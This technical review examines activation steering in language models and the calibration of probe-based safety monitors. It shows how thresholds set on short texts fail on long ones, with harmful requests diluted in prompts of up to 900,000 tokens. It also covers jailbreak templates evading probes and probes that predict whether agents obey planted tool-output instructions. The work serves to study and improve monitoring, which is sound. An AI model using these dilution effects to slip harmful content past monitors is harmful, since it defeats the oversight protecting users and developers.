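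Accuracy was more sensitive to steering strength, falling by 3.12 percentage points at α = 1 and 1.62 at α = 0.5, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, was steered at α = 1.5. At α = 2, it often got stuck in loops and reached the token limit in 39% of its attempts at competition problems. If a developer fixed the steering strength at 1.5 times the average norm, a token whose norm was 25% below average would receive a relative strength of 2. With a coefficient of variation of 12.5%, such a token would be two standard deviations below average, so few tokens would be steered this strongly. Variation in norms is more likely to cause damage when the chosen strength is already close to the level at which the model starts to fail.

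### Accumulation in the key–value cache

The effect of steering can also change over a long output even when all norms are equal. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at every layer in a *key–value cache* to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) that the effects of steering at every step compound. Adding αv at one layer changes the token's activations in all later layers, and therefore the keys and values stored there. Later tokens attend to these altered keys and values and also have αv added to their own activations, so small changes could add up to too much steering. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure it.

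Steering can grow stronger as steered tokens accumulate in the cache, but attention limits this growth. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its output depends on the share of attention that goes to steered tokens, not on their number. After an unsteered prompt of 1,000 tokens, a head that attends evenly gives steered tokens 9% of its attention when the model has generated 100 of them, 50% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. The indirect dose increases tenfold over that range and then levels off. Within the network, a change can also pass through only as many attention steps as there are layers above the steered one.

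To make small models reason step by step, Belitsky and colleagues changed the stored keys and values of one prompt token, once, at every layer, which avoids repeated additions. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge rose in all six models tested, including from 74.3% to 79.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose slightly in four models and fell slightly in two. A single change can therefore influence a whole answer. But comparing this method with ordinary steering does not isolate the effect of accumulation, because the two methods also differ in which layers they change.

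#### What VERS found in long answers

Vitenko tested whether steering fades or accumulates. Qwen3-1.7B answered 120 questions, mostly school mathematics, using up to 6,144 tokens for each. Vitenko compared no steering, steering at every paragraph break, and adding a random vector of the same length at the same breaks. The table shows the share of paragraphs that began with a doubt.

| Paragraph in the answer | No steering | Steering | Random vector |
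|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th–15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect did not fade, and the text did not deteriorate as it might from accumulation. Paragraphs stayed about the same length, and repetition decreased over the course of the steered answers. Steered answers are shorter, so fewer of them reach the later rows.

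A second test measured the influence of the cache alone. Vitenko took 789 steered answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each through the model twice with identical text, once with the additions and once without. About 1% of the tokens came right after a steered paragraph break, and the additions typically made these tokens several hundred times more likely. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For 99.1% of them, the probability changed by less than about 20%, and the median change was zero.

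This is good evidence against accumulation when steering is sparse. VERS changes about 3–5% of an answer's tokens, so a head that attends evenly would give steered tokens no more than about 5% of its attention. We can't infer much from this result about steering every token, which made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation in other work that Vitenko cites.

The experiment also doesn't test a fixed α, since the strength scales with each activation's norm. That scaling may matter more at paragraph breaks, because newlines are among the tokens that most often become sinks. If a newline has a massive activation, adding a vector of fixed length would barely change the activation's direction.

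The direction itself still worked at later positions. In another test, on 200 questions, steering from the first paragraph break saved 48.6% of tokens, and steering only after 1,024 generated tokens saved 44.2%.

### Influence of the first steered token

If most of steering's influence comes from the first token or two, steering strength at later tokens matters less. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this with *prefix steering*, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a set number of tokens. The shortest version steers only at that last prompt token, and the model then generates its response without further steering.

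They used four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, express positive sentiment, be polite, and give the final answer to a math problem in each of two formats. For additive steering, they set α to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 times the layer's average norm. For each model and task, they used 50 examples to find the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a test of general ability.

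Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control achieved by steering the whole output, and usually preserved more of the model's ability. In OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix increased refusals only modestly and reduced accuracy on general questions more. Steering the whole output gave stronger control in some cases. Zhu and Zhu also tried strengths that declined gradually or adapted to the model's state. These gave more control in several settings, but did not consistently improve both control and ability.

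One steered token can replace several weaker ones because later tokens attend to it. To have about the same effect on one attention head as adding λv at every position in a set S, a single position j needs a strength of

β = λ Σ_{i ∈ S} a_i / a_j

where a_i is the attention weight on position i before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If a head attends equally to ten steered tokens, steering just one of them requires ten times the strength. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering at 128 positions with steering at one. Of the single-token strengths they tried, the one given by this formula came closest to reproducing the attention output. The formula omits normalization, which limits how much one token can contribute however large β becomes.

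These results weaken the case that variation in norms over a long output matters for control. Single-token steering changes only the activation at the last prompt token, and the norm there usually varies little between prompts. Gemma-2-9B-it is an exception, so the relative strength of single-token steering could differ considerably between prompts in that model.

### Steered text that sustains itself

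The effect of a brief intervention can also last because the model's output becomes part of its input. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering the last prompt token makes the model begin its answer to a dangerous chemistry question with "Sorry", and it continues to refuse without further steering. Once "Sorry" is in the context, a refusal is the natural continuation, even for an unsteered model.

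Later effects are harder to explain this way. In the formatting tasks, the model writes out its reasoning before giving the final answer on the last line, in responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Steering at the start still influenced how it wrote that line. Either the reasoning text or the altered activations in the cache may have carried the influence, and Zhu and Zhu do not separate these possibilities. Running the same text with and without the initial steering, as in the VERS test, would separate them. If the last line were equally likely in both runs, the text alone would be enough to explain the effect.

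Some behaviours need repeated steering to continue. In the VERS test, the steered answers already contained earlier paragraphs written under steering, yet when Vitenko removed the additions, the words that opened the next paragraph became far less likely. The model needed to be steered again at each break. A refusal depends largely on one choice at the start, while a reasoning model can start doubting again at every new paragraph. Prefix steering should therefore suit behaviours like refusal better, although the formatting results show that it can affect text beyond the opening words.

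### Which failures the norm argument explains

| Observation | Do differences in norm explain it? |
|---|---|
| The same α is too weak in one layer and too strong in another | Yes, because norms grow with depth |
| Steering hardly moves the first token and other sinks | Yes, but this probably has little effect on the text |
| A huge coefficient on two prompt tokens leaves the text readable | No. Normalization limits the turn at any norm, and the rest of the prompt is intact |
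| Steering the last prompt token of GPT-2-XL breaks the syntax | Probably not. That token directly determines the next word |
| Steering every token harms general ability more than steering one | Probably not. More tokens receive a dose, even if all doses are equal |
| The same vector acts differently at different points in a conversation | Mostly not. The content of the conversation can change the concept's direction |

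The argument could still apply to models whose activation norms vary more, such as the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. If that model falls into a loop and the norms of the repeated tokens grow tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, a steering vector of length 20 rotates their activations by 1.1 degrees instead of 11.3. Steering would then weaken when it was most needed to break the loop.

None of these experiments kept α fixed and compared its effect at each position with the norm there. Such a test would also need the same preceding text with and without steering, because text generated under steering could itself produce a trend across positions.

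## Why a probe threshold set on short texts fails on long ones

A probe-based monitor needs good *ranking*, meaning that harmful texts score higher than harmless ones. It also needs good *calibration*, meaning that its threshold still gives the error rate the developer intended. A new threshold can restore calibration but not ranking.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated, as Shire and Kim's frozen probes were. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will follow planted instructions it has just read in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it flagged no cases at all, missing all 38 in which the agent obeyed at least once. For two related monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had set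 the thresholds on separate tasks, whose scores were distributed differently from those in the test.

Choosing a probe by its AUROC can mean choosing the one that performs worse at the threshold in use. In an exploratory test on another dataset, Gao trained a probe for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms it caught 81.1% of the positive cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms.

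### What a small shift does to the false-alarm rate

Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them, and a threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1%. The table shows what happens if the scores change but the thresholds stay fixed.

| Harmless scores | Flagged at 2.33 | Flagged at 3.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
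| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 3.4% | 0.48% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.25 | 3.1% | 0.67% |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1.25 | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| Mean −0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.23% | 0.02% |

The same shift multiplies false alarms by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. Changing both the mean and the spread multiplies them by 7 at the lower threshold and by 19 at the higher one. Monitors for rare misuse need strict thresholds because nearly all of their traffic is harmless.

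A downward shift in scores reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more harmful texts, so it looks like an improvement to a developer who counts only false alarms. Suppose harmful texts score 3 on average, also with a standard deviation of 1. The lower threshold catches 75% of them, but only 57% if every score falls by 0.5. The ranking is unchanged, so lowering the threshold by 0.5 restores both error rates.

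Changing the threshold cannot fix some failures. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They measured only how well the probes' scores ranked the answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one probe scored 0.63 when its training and test data matched, and 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset for a different task. On long outputs, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.04 with the same change. New probes trained on each dataset could still find the information, so the direction that carried it had changed. Similarly, *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes on a prompt's final token miss harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, and that a lower threshold would only add false alarms. These tests changed the task or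 the wording, so they provide little evidence about length.

### How averaging dilutes a short passage

Averaging can hide a harmful passage in a long text even if no activation has shifted. Take a probe that averages its token scores and flags a text whose average is above 0. Harmless tokens score −1 on average, and a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 5. In a text of n tokens, the average is about

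−1 + 50 × 6 / n

which is positive only if the text is shorter than 300 tokens. At 900,000 tokens the passage raises the average from −1 to −0.9997. To trigger the alarm there, its tokens would have to score about 18,000 each.

A lower threshold for long texts doesn't solve the problem. If the scores of individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The passage therefore raises the average by

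(300/n) / (2/√n) = 150/√n

standard deviations. That is 8.7 at 300 tokens but only 0.16 at 900,000, where a threshold reset to give 1% false alarms would catch 1.5% of the harmful texts. Dilution therefore destroys the ranking as well as the calibration. Real texts also differ in their average score because of topic and style, which makes the passage even harder to notice.

#### The false-alarm rate of an average

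Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what happens to harmless texts. They study detectors of AI-written text, which also average a score over tokens and compare the result with a threshold. If a threshold lies z standard deviations above the mean for texts of n₀ tokens, the share of harmless texts it flags at length n is

1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A threshold with 1% false alarms has z = 2.33. On texts a quarter as long it flags 12.2% of harmless texts, and on texts four times as long about two in a million. A probe that averages should therefore go quiet as texts get longer.

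The formula assumes that harmless tokens have the same average score at every length. With an average μ(n) that depends on length, and independent tokens of standard deviation σ, the rate becomes

1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀) + √n (μ(n₀) − μ(n)) / σ)

This formula omits Janga and Zhan's factor for dependence between tokens. The √n in the second term makes a small shift matter more in a long text. Suppose σ = 1 and a developer sets the threshold for 1% false alarms at 100 tokens, which puts it 0.233 above the mean. At 10,000 tokens, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. If a positional offset raises the average token score by 0.2, the probe flags about 0.05% of harmless texts, but if the offset is 0.3, it flags practically all of them. For a single token, with the threshold also set for 1% false alarms, a shift of 0.3 would raise the rate only to 2.1%.

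Text length can affect both the mean and the spread of a real detector's scores. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200-token passages and applied them to 10-token passages. For Binoculars, a detector whose average score on human text is the same at every length, false alarms rose to 29.4%, compared with the 36% predicted by the simple formula. A second detector scores a passage by its average log-probability under GPT-2, and that average falls from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. Its false alarms fell to 1.0%, because the shift in the mean outweighed the wider spread. A drift in a probe's average score could likewise reverse the effect of length on its false alarm rate.

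### How a maximum accumulates false alarms

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, since harmless tokens cannot lower a maximum. But each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, a text of n tokens triggers an alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a probe flags a text when any token crosses the threshold, and each token in a harmless text has an independent probability p of doing so. To flag only 1% of harmless texts with 100 tokens, p must be about 0.0001. The same threshold then flags 63% of harmless texts with 10,000 tokens and practically every one with 900,000.

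The 63% figure assumes that the hundred blocks of 100 tokens in the long text are independent of one another, even if neighbouring tokens are not. Each block triggers a false alarm with probability 1%, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But blocks from one text share a topic, so they may not be independent. Gao, who applies the formula to an agent's repeated attempts at a task, also gives limits that hold under any dependence. If each of n blocks has a false-alarm rate of p, the overall rate is between p and np, which here means between 1% and 100%. The low end occurs if all the false alarms fall in the same few texts, for example harmless discussions of computer security, and the high end if no text has more than one.

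Raising the threshold can compensate for accumulation much better than lowering it can compensate for dilution. If token scores are normal, keeping false alarms at 1% requires a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations at 100 tokens, 4.8 at 10,000 and 5.6 at 900,000. A harmful token that scores 8 standard deviations exceeds all three thresholds. The threshold has to rise more with length if the distribution has heavier tails.

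Technical vocabulary can also make the tail heavy, regardless of a text's length. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes dominated by a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms on harmless expert discussions of biology, which use the same terms as dangerous requests. Their probe averages scores over 16-token windows, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. They also penalized uneven scores on harmless texts during training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the resulting probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. Its threshold should still depend on length, because a longer text has more windows from which the eight highest are drawn. The windows overlap, so a single stretch of 23 tokens can supply all eight.

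#### Why short windows help

Averaging over a short window and then taking the highest window is a compromise. Suppose harmless tokens have independent scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the tokens in a 50-token harmful passage have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. If a text of 900,000 tokens is scored by its highest single token, the threshold must be 5.6 to keep false alarms at 1%. The harmful passage has less than a 1% chance of containing a token that scores that high.

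The average of a 10-token window has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a threshold of 1.8 is enough. The passage contains five separate windows, each averaging about 2, so the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is over 99%. A single stray token adds only a tenth of its score to a window's average. A window much longer than the passage would dilute the passage's signal again.

### Probes for Gemini on prompts of 900,000 tokens

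Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using about 3,200 examples, none of them long. They chose each threshold on separate short examples by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

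The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit. Each harmless prompt was a coding question with the contents of several related code repositories added before or after it. The harmful prompts had a cyberattack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

#### The aggregation rules

The simplest probe computes w·h_j for each token j and takes the mean. A variant applies the same kind of trained probe differently at test time. It keeps a running average in which each new token gets half of the weight,

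E_j = ½ w·h_j + ½ E_(j−1)

and takes the highest value that E_j reaches. The last four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so this is nearly a maximum over very short windows.

The other probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector y_j. An *attention probe* has several heads. Each has a vector v that scores tokens and a vector q that decides how much each token counts:

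Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

The probe sums the results of its heads. *MultiMax* drops the weights and sums the highest v·y_j from each head, which can come from a different token for each head.

The *max of rolling means* probe computes the attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe, with 10 heads, for their further experiments.

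#### Results

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each probe missed and the share of ordinary harmless prompts that it flagged.

| Training and aggregation | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
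| Trained with attention, tested with MultiMax | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax in training and testing, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Max of rolling means (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

On short prompts, the probes perform similarly, with miss rates between 8% and 14%. On long ones, miss rates range from 0% to 99% and false-alarm rates from 0% to 82%. A developer who tests only on short prompts can therefore hardly tell the probes' aggregation rules apart. Stacey and colleagues found the same pattern in their uncertainty probes, where the choice of aggregation rule made little difference on familiar data but a considerable one on other data. Some probes missed fewer of the long harmful prompts, possibly because those prompts contain different requests from the short ones.

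The errors are in the directions expected from the arithmetic. Both rules that average over the whole prompt miss most attacks but rarely raise false alarms, while the rules that take a maximum miss almost no attacks but raise many false alarms.

Attention weighting gives a probe only limited protection from dilution because, as in the model's own attention, a fixed lead in score counts for less as other tokens accumulate. A 50-token harmful passage with a lead of 5 gets only 0.8% of the weight among 900,000 other tokens, and training on short examples does little to produce a larger lead. The paper's results table shows that the attention probe raised no false alarms on long contexts but missed 87.88% of attacks, which contradicts a passage in the text that attributes too many alarms on long contexts to the probe's weighting.

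For the maxima, the greater number of chances for a false alarm in a long text could alone explain the false alarms. If the 20-head MultiMax probe flags 1.12% of short prompts, it has an 82% chance of flagging at least one of 153 independent short prompts. A 900,000-token prompt is as long as 900 texts of 1,000 tokens, which is more than enough for 153 chances. By the same calculation, the false-alarm rate on long prompts corresponds to about 14 independent short prompts for the linear probe's running average and fewer than two for the selected probe. The selected probe's few false alarms on short prompts may come from unusual texts rather than random peaks, in which case extra length would add few new ones.

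Much of the MultiMax failure came from poor calibration. Kramár and colleagues also chose thresholds with a rule that counted a false alarm fifty times as much as a missed attack. With that rule, the 20-head MultiMax probe's false alarms on long prompts dropped from 82.14% to 23.40%, while misses rose only from 0.0% to 0.87%. But the same threshold applied to short prompts, where misses rose from 9.51% to 18.33%. The comparison isn't exact, because they also used each rule to pick the best of 100 training runs, so the two sets of results may come from different runs.

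Training on long prompts brought the attention probe to 1.34% misses and 1.17% false alarms, so this kind of probe can handle long texts if its training includes them. This raised the training cost 22-fold, mainly because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe nearly matched these error rates without any long training examples. Its 1.23% false-alarm rate may still be too high for a service with millions of users, and the estimate is based on about ten false alarms among 812 harmless long prompts.

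### Shifted activations or aggregation?

The Gemini tests do not separate the effect of shifted activations from that of aggregation, but the linear probe results strongly suggest that aggregation caused most of the misses. Replacing the mean token score with the highest running average cut misses on long prompts from 99.13% to 1.73%, with false alarms at 13.55%. If the probe's direction had become useless at late positions, it would have flagged harmful and harmless prompts equally often. The token scores therefore still contained most of the evidence that the mean had diluted.

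Shifted activations could still contribute in two ways. Scores on harmless text might rise or spread out at late positions, which would add false alarms when the probe uses the maximum score. Harmful requests might also score lower deep inside a long prompt than on their own, but not by enough for a probe using the maximum to miss them. Results broken down by the request's position would help, but the published tables pool the three placements.

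A cleaner test would vary where the activations come from separately from how many scores the rule combines, keeping the probe and threshold fixed:

| | Aggregate over the harmful passage only | Aggregate over the whole long text |
|---|---|---|
| Run each part of the text through the model separately | Starting point | Effect of aggregation alone |
| Run the long text through the model in one piece | Effect of shifted activations alone | Both, as in deployment |

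For the top right cell, the tester would cut the long prompt into short pieces, run each one separately, and combine all the token scores as if they came from a single text. Comparing this cell with the bottom right one would show how much the long context changes the outcome. Repeating all four cells with a harmless passage in place of the harmful one would show the effect on false alarms. The bottom row still mixes the effect of position with that of the preceding text, so the tester should average over many different preceding texts. No published study appears to have run this test on a probe.

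#### Evidence from guardrail models

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a related test on guardrails, which are language models trained to label a text as safe or unsafe. They placed a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of harmful texts that the guardrails caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. In a control that removed the dilution, they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, and the share fell less, from 85.4% to 67.5%.

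They conclude that dilution does more damage than length, and the gap between 51 and 18 percentage points is large. But each copy in the control also adds evidence of harm, which may hide part of the effect of length. The remaining drop may also come from texts that exceed a guardrail's context window.

These guardrails have no aggregation rule outside the model, so the dilution must happen inside it. In six guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured attention to the harmful passage from the last input token, where the model forms its verdict. This attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text grew 128-fold. When they removed everything except the harmful passage, the guardrails caught 70.2% of harmful inputs instead of 47.8%. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead, the guardrails caught 24.0%, so shortening the input was not enough by itself.

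Dilution can also affect a probe that reads only the last token of a prompt. Such a probe doesn't average token scores, but the one activation it reads depends on the information the model's attention mechanism has combined from the text. In the table above, this effect would appear as a shift in the activations.

Stronger models seem less prone to failing on long texts. Kramár and colleagues also prompted Gemini models to classify the same texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% and 6.06%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and 13.42%. For the two larger models, a prompt of 900,000 tokens was no harder to classify than a short one.

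### A threshold that moved more with text type than with length

One published measurement involves no aggregation. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) use a probe to decide at which tokens to steer a model away from reciting its training data. For Pythia-2.8B, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the probe's scores on text from the Pile, the model's training data, so the probe should flag 10% of tokens. They then applied the same threshold to other texts.

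The last column below gives the shift in the average score that would produce each rate, assuming the scores are normally distributed with a constant spread.

| Text | Tokens tested | Tokens above the threshold | Equivalent shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile text held out from calibration | 31,600 | 10.06% | 0.00 |
| Contexts of 600 tokens | 86,580 | 11.32% | +0.07 |
| Text with many names | 61,668 | 10.68% | +0.04 |
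| Chat instructions (UltraChat) | 73,388 | 12.65% | +0.14 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 31,096 | 5.72% | −0.30 |
| Answers with many numbers | 29,381 | 3.80% | −0.49 |

Longer contexts changed the flag rate by little more than one percentage point, while across text types it ranged from 3.8% to 12.7%. At a stricter threshold meant to flag 1% of tokens, a shift of +0.07 would raise the rate to 1.2%, and a shift of −0.49 would lower it to 0.24%.

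Zhang and colleagues point out that these are not false-alarm rates, because they had no labels showing which tokens the model was really reciting. The result for longer contexts also pools all the positions in them, so it could hide a larger change near token 600. Even 600 tokens is very short compared with the prompts in the Gemini tests. Still, the result directly measures how a fixed threshold behaves on individual tokens, and length had little effect over this range.

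Detectors of AI-written text are just as sensitive to the kind of text. Janga and Zhan cut passages from a mixture of sources to 50 tokens and set a threshold for 5% false alarms on the whole mixture. That overall rate hid a difference between sources, because the threshold flagged 13.2% of the human-written passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news.

The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3.03% of attacks in prompts of 900,000 tokens, but 42.46% of short attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

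## Normalizing activations, steering strengths and probe inputs

Rescaling is the most direct remedy for activations of unequal size. A developer can scale the steering strength with the activation norm, or rescale a probe's inputs to length 1, without knowing a token's position.

### What each steering rule keeps constant

Let c be an activation's concept score before steering, which is its cosine with the steering direction v. Let v_⊥ be the unit vector at right angles to v for which

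h_t = r_t (c v + √(1 − c²) v_⊥)

All the rules below move the activation within the plane spanned by v and v_⊥. In the table, r̄ is the layer's average norm, κ is a chosen fraction, γ is the target concept score, and θ is the angle between h_t and v.

| Rule | Steered activation | What is the same for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Scale to the layer's average norm | h_t + κ r̄ v | Length of the added vector |
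| Scale to each token's norm | h_t + κ r_t v | Relative strength |
| Rotate by a fixed angle Δ | r_t (cos(θ − Δ) v + sin(θ − Δ) v_⊥) | Size of the turn, with the norm unchanged |
| Add until the concept score is γ | h_t + α_t v | Final concept score |
| Rotate until the concept score is γ | r_t (γ v + √(1 − γ²) v_⊥) | Final concept score, with the norm unchanged |

To compare the rules, suppose that each takes a token with norm 100 and concept score 0 to a concept score of 0.45. Two other tokens then end up in different places:

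| Rule | Norm 100, c = 0 | Norm 50, c = 0 | Norm 100, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector of length 50 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Add half of each token's norm | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Rotate by 26.6 degrees | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Set the concept score to 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Aparin and Gaintseva derive the strength that the additive target-score rule needs. Adding αv changes only the part of the activation along v:

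h_t + αv = (r_t c + α) v + r_t √(1 − c²) v_⊥

The cosine with v equals γ when the first part is γ/√(1 − γ²) times as long as the second. Solving for α gives

α = r_t (γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For a token with c = 0, α is a fixed fraction of the norm, so this rule matches the one that scales to each token's norm. If a token already scores above the target, α is negative and steering moves the token away from the concept. For example, with c = 0.4 and γ = 0.3, α is −0.11 times the norm. This could matter in a long text about the concept, where many tokens start with high scores.

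### How a sink spoils an average norm

A steering strength in raw units is hard to interpret outside the model and layer it was chosen for. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average activation norms of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, each at the layer they steered. A steering vector of length 10 is therefore 29% of the average norm in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.6% in Qwen3-1.7B.

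*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the steering strength α to a fraction of the layer's activation norm, so that steering is comparably strong in models of different sizes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the raw coefficient but also reports the ratio of the added vector's length to the layer's typical activation norm. Both conventions make it easier to compare layers and models, but every token in a layer still receives the same vector.

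They also depend on which tokens go into the average. If a calibration text has 99 tokens of norm 100 and a sink of norm 5,000, the average norm is

(99 × 100 + 5,000) / 100 = 149

With 999 ordinary tokens and the same sink, the average norm is about 105. A developer who sets α to 20% of the average would get 29.8 from the short text and 21.0 from the long one. Steering at these strengths would rotate an ordinary token's activation by 16.6 and 11.9 degrees, although ordinary tokens have the same norm in both texts. The root mean square is even more sensitive to the sink, at 510 for the short text and 187 for the long one. The median is 100 for both.

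Something like this seems to have happened to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who averaged norms over all tokens of six short prompts, including the chat template. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to an activation of norm 1,577 should lengthen the activation by a factor of 1.18 and turn it by 32 degrees. They measured a factor of 1.57 and a turn of 50 degrees (a cosine of 0.64 between the original and steered activations).

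They attribute the difference to generated tokens, whose norms average about 840. But they took these measurements on prompt tokens, so most prompt tokens probably had norms near 840 too. A sink would explain the higher average, though they do not mention one. In a 25-token prompt, a single token of norm 19,000 would raise the average from 840 to 1,577.

The remedy is to use the median, or to drop extreme tokens before averaging. It also helps to measure the norm on the kind of token that will be steered, usually generated tokens.

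### Scaling to each token's norm

Scaling α to each token's own norm requires no calibration text, so a sink cannot affect the strength at other tokens. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) adds δ · RMS(h_t) · v. Since RMS(h_t) is the norm divided by √d, a δ of 8 in a model with 4,096 dimensions makes the added vector one eighth as long as the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the strength as a fraction of the norm itself and tries fractions from 0 to 1.

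For most generated tokens, this refinement makes little difference. Where norms vary by about 12.5%, a vector scaled to a clean average already has nearly the right strength relative to each token. It matters more in models such as Gemma-2-9B-it, or at tokens that may have massive activations.

At a sink, however, scaling the steering vector to the activation's norm may do harm by disturbing the key that other tokens' queries normally match. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation turns the activation by 27 degrees. Steering only generated tokens avoids the sink at the first position, but not sinks that form later.

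Interventions of equal relative strength can also have different effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared three interventions in Qwen3-1.7B that lengthened and turned the activations by about the same amount. When they subtracted three autoencoder features together, the model filled recipes and instructions with placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. With random directions, it did so in 6 of 2,400. Subtracting a single feature had a different effect from the other two.

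### The case for rotation

Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Angular Steering* that steering should change only an activation's direction. They point out that the normalization before each attention and feed-forward step removes the norm anyway, and that additive strengths are hard to tune because norms grow with depth. They also show that older methods are special cases of rotation once the norm is fixed. Adding the steering direction v rotates the activation towards v by less than 180 degrees, and ablation, which removes the component along v, rotates the activation until it is at right angles to v.

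An angle is easier to search over than a raw strength. When tuning their steering methods, Zhu and Zhu chose among five target angles from 10 to 90 degrees for a norm-preserving method, but tried strengths that differed by a factor of 1,000 for additive steering.

Vu and Nguyen rotate activations within a fixed plane. One axis is the steering direction, and the other comes from how that direction varies across layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused a request for a hoax website at 20 degrees and complied at 200 degrees. At 300 degrees, it called the request unethical and offered an educational website instead.

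Their argument from normalization is strongest for their own design, which rotates the normalized copy that each step receives and leaves the original activation in the residual stream. If a method rotates the stream instead, the norm still determines how far later layers can change the result's direction.

#### Evidence for and against

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that a spherical rotation protected models against harmful prompts better than a matched additive update. The two methods moved the activations in visibly different patterns, so preserving the norm may not be the only reason the rotation worked better.

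Some rotation methods also choose which tokens to steer. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes Spherical Steering (You and colleagues, 2026), which rotates an activation towards a concept only when the activation points far enough towards the concept's opposite. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this kind of rotation but not a version without the condition, so its results cannot separate the benefit of rotating from the benefit of leaving most tokens unchanged.

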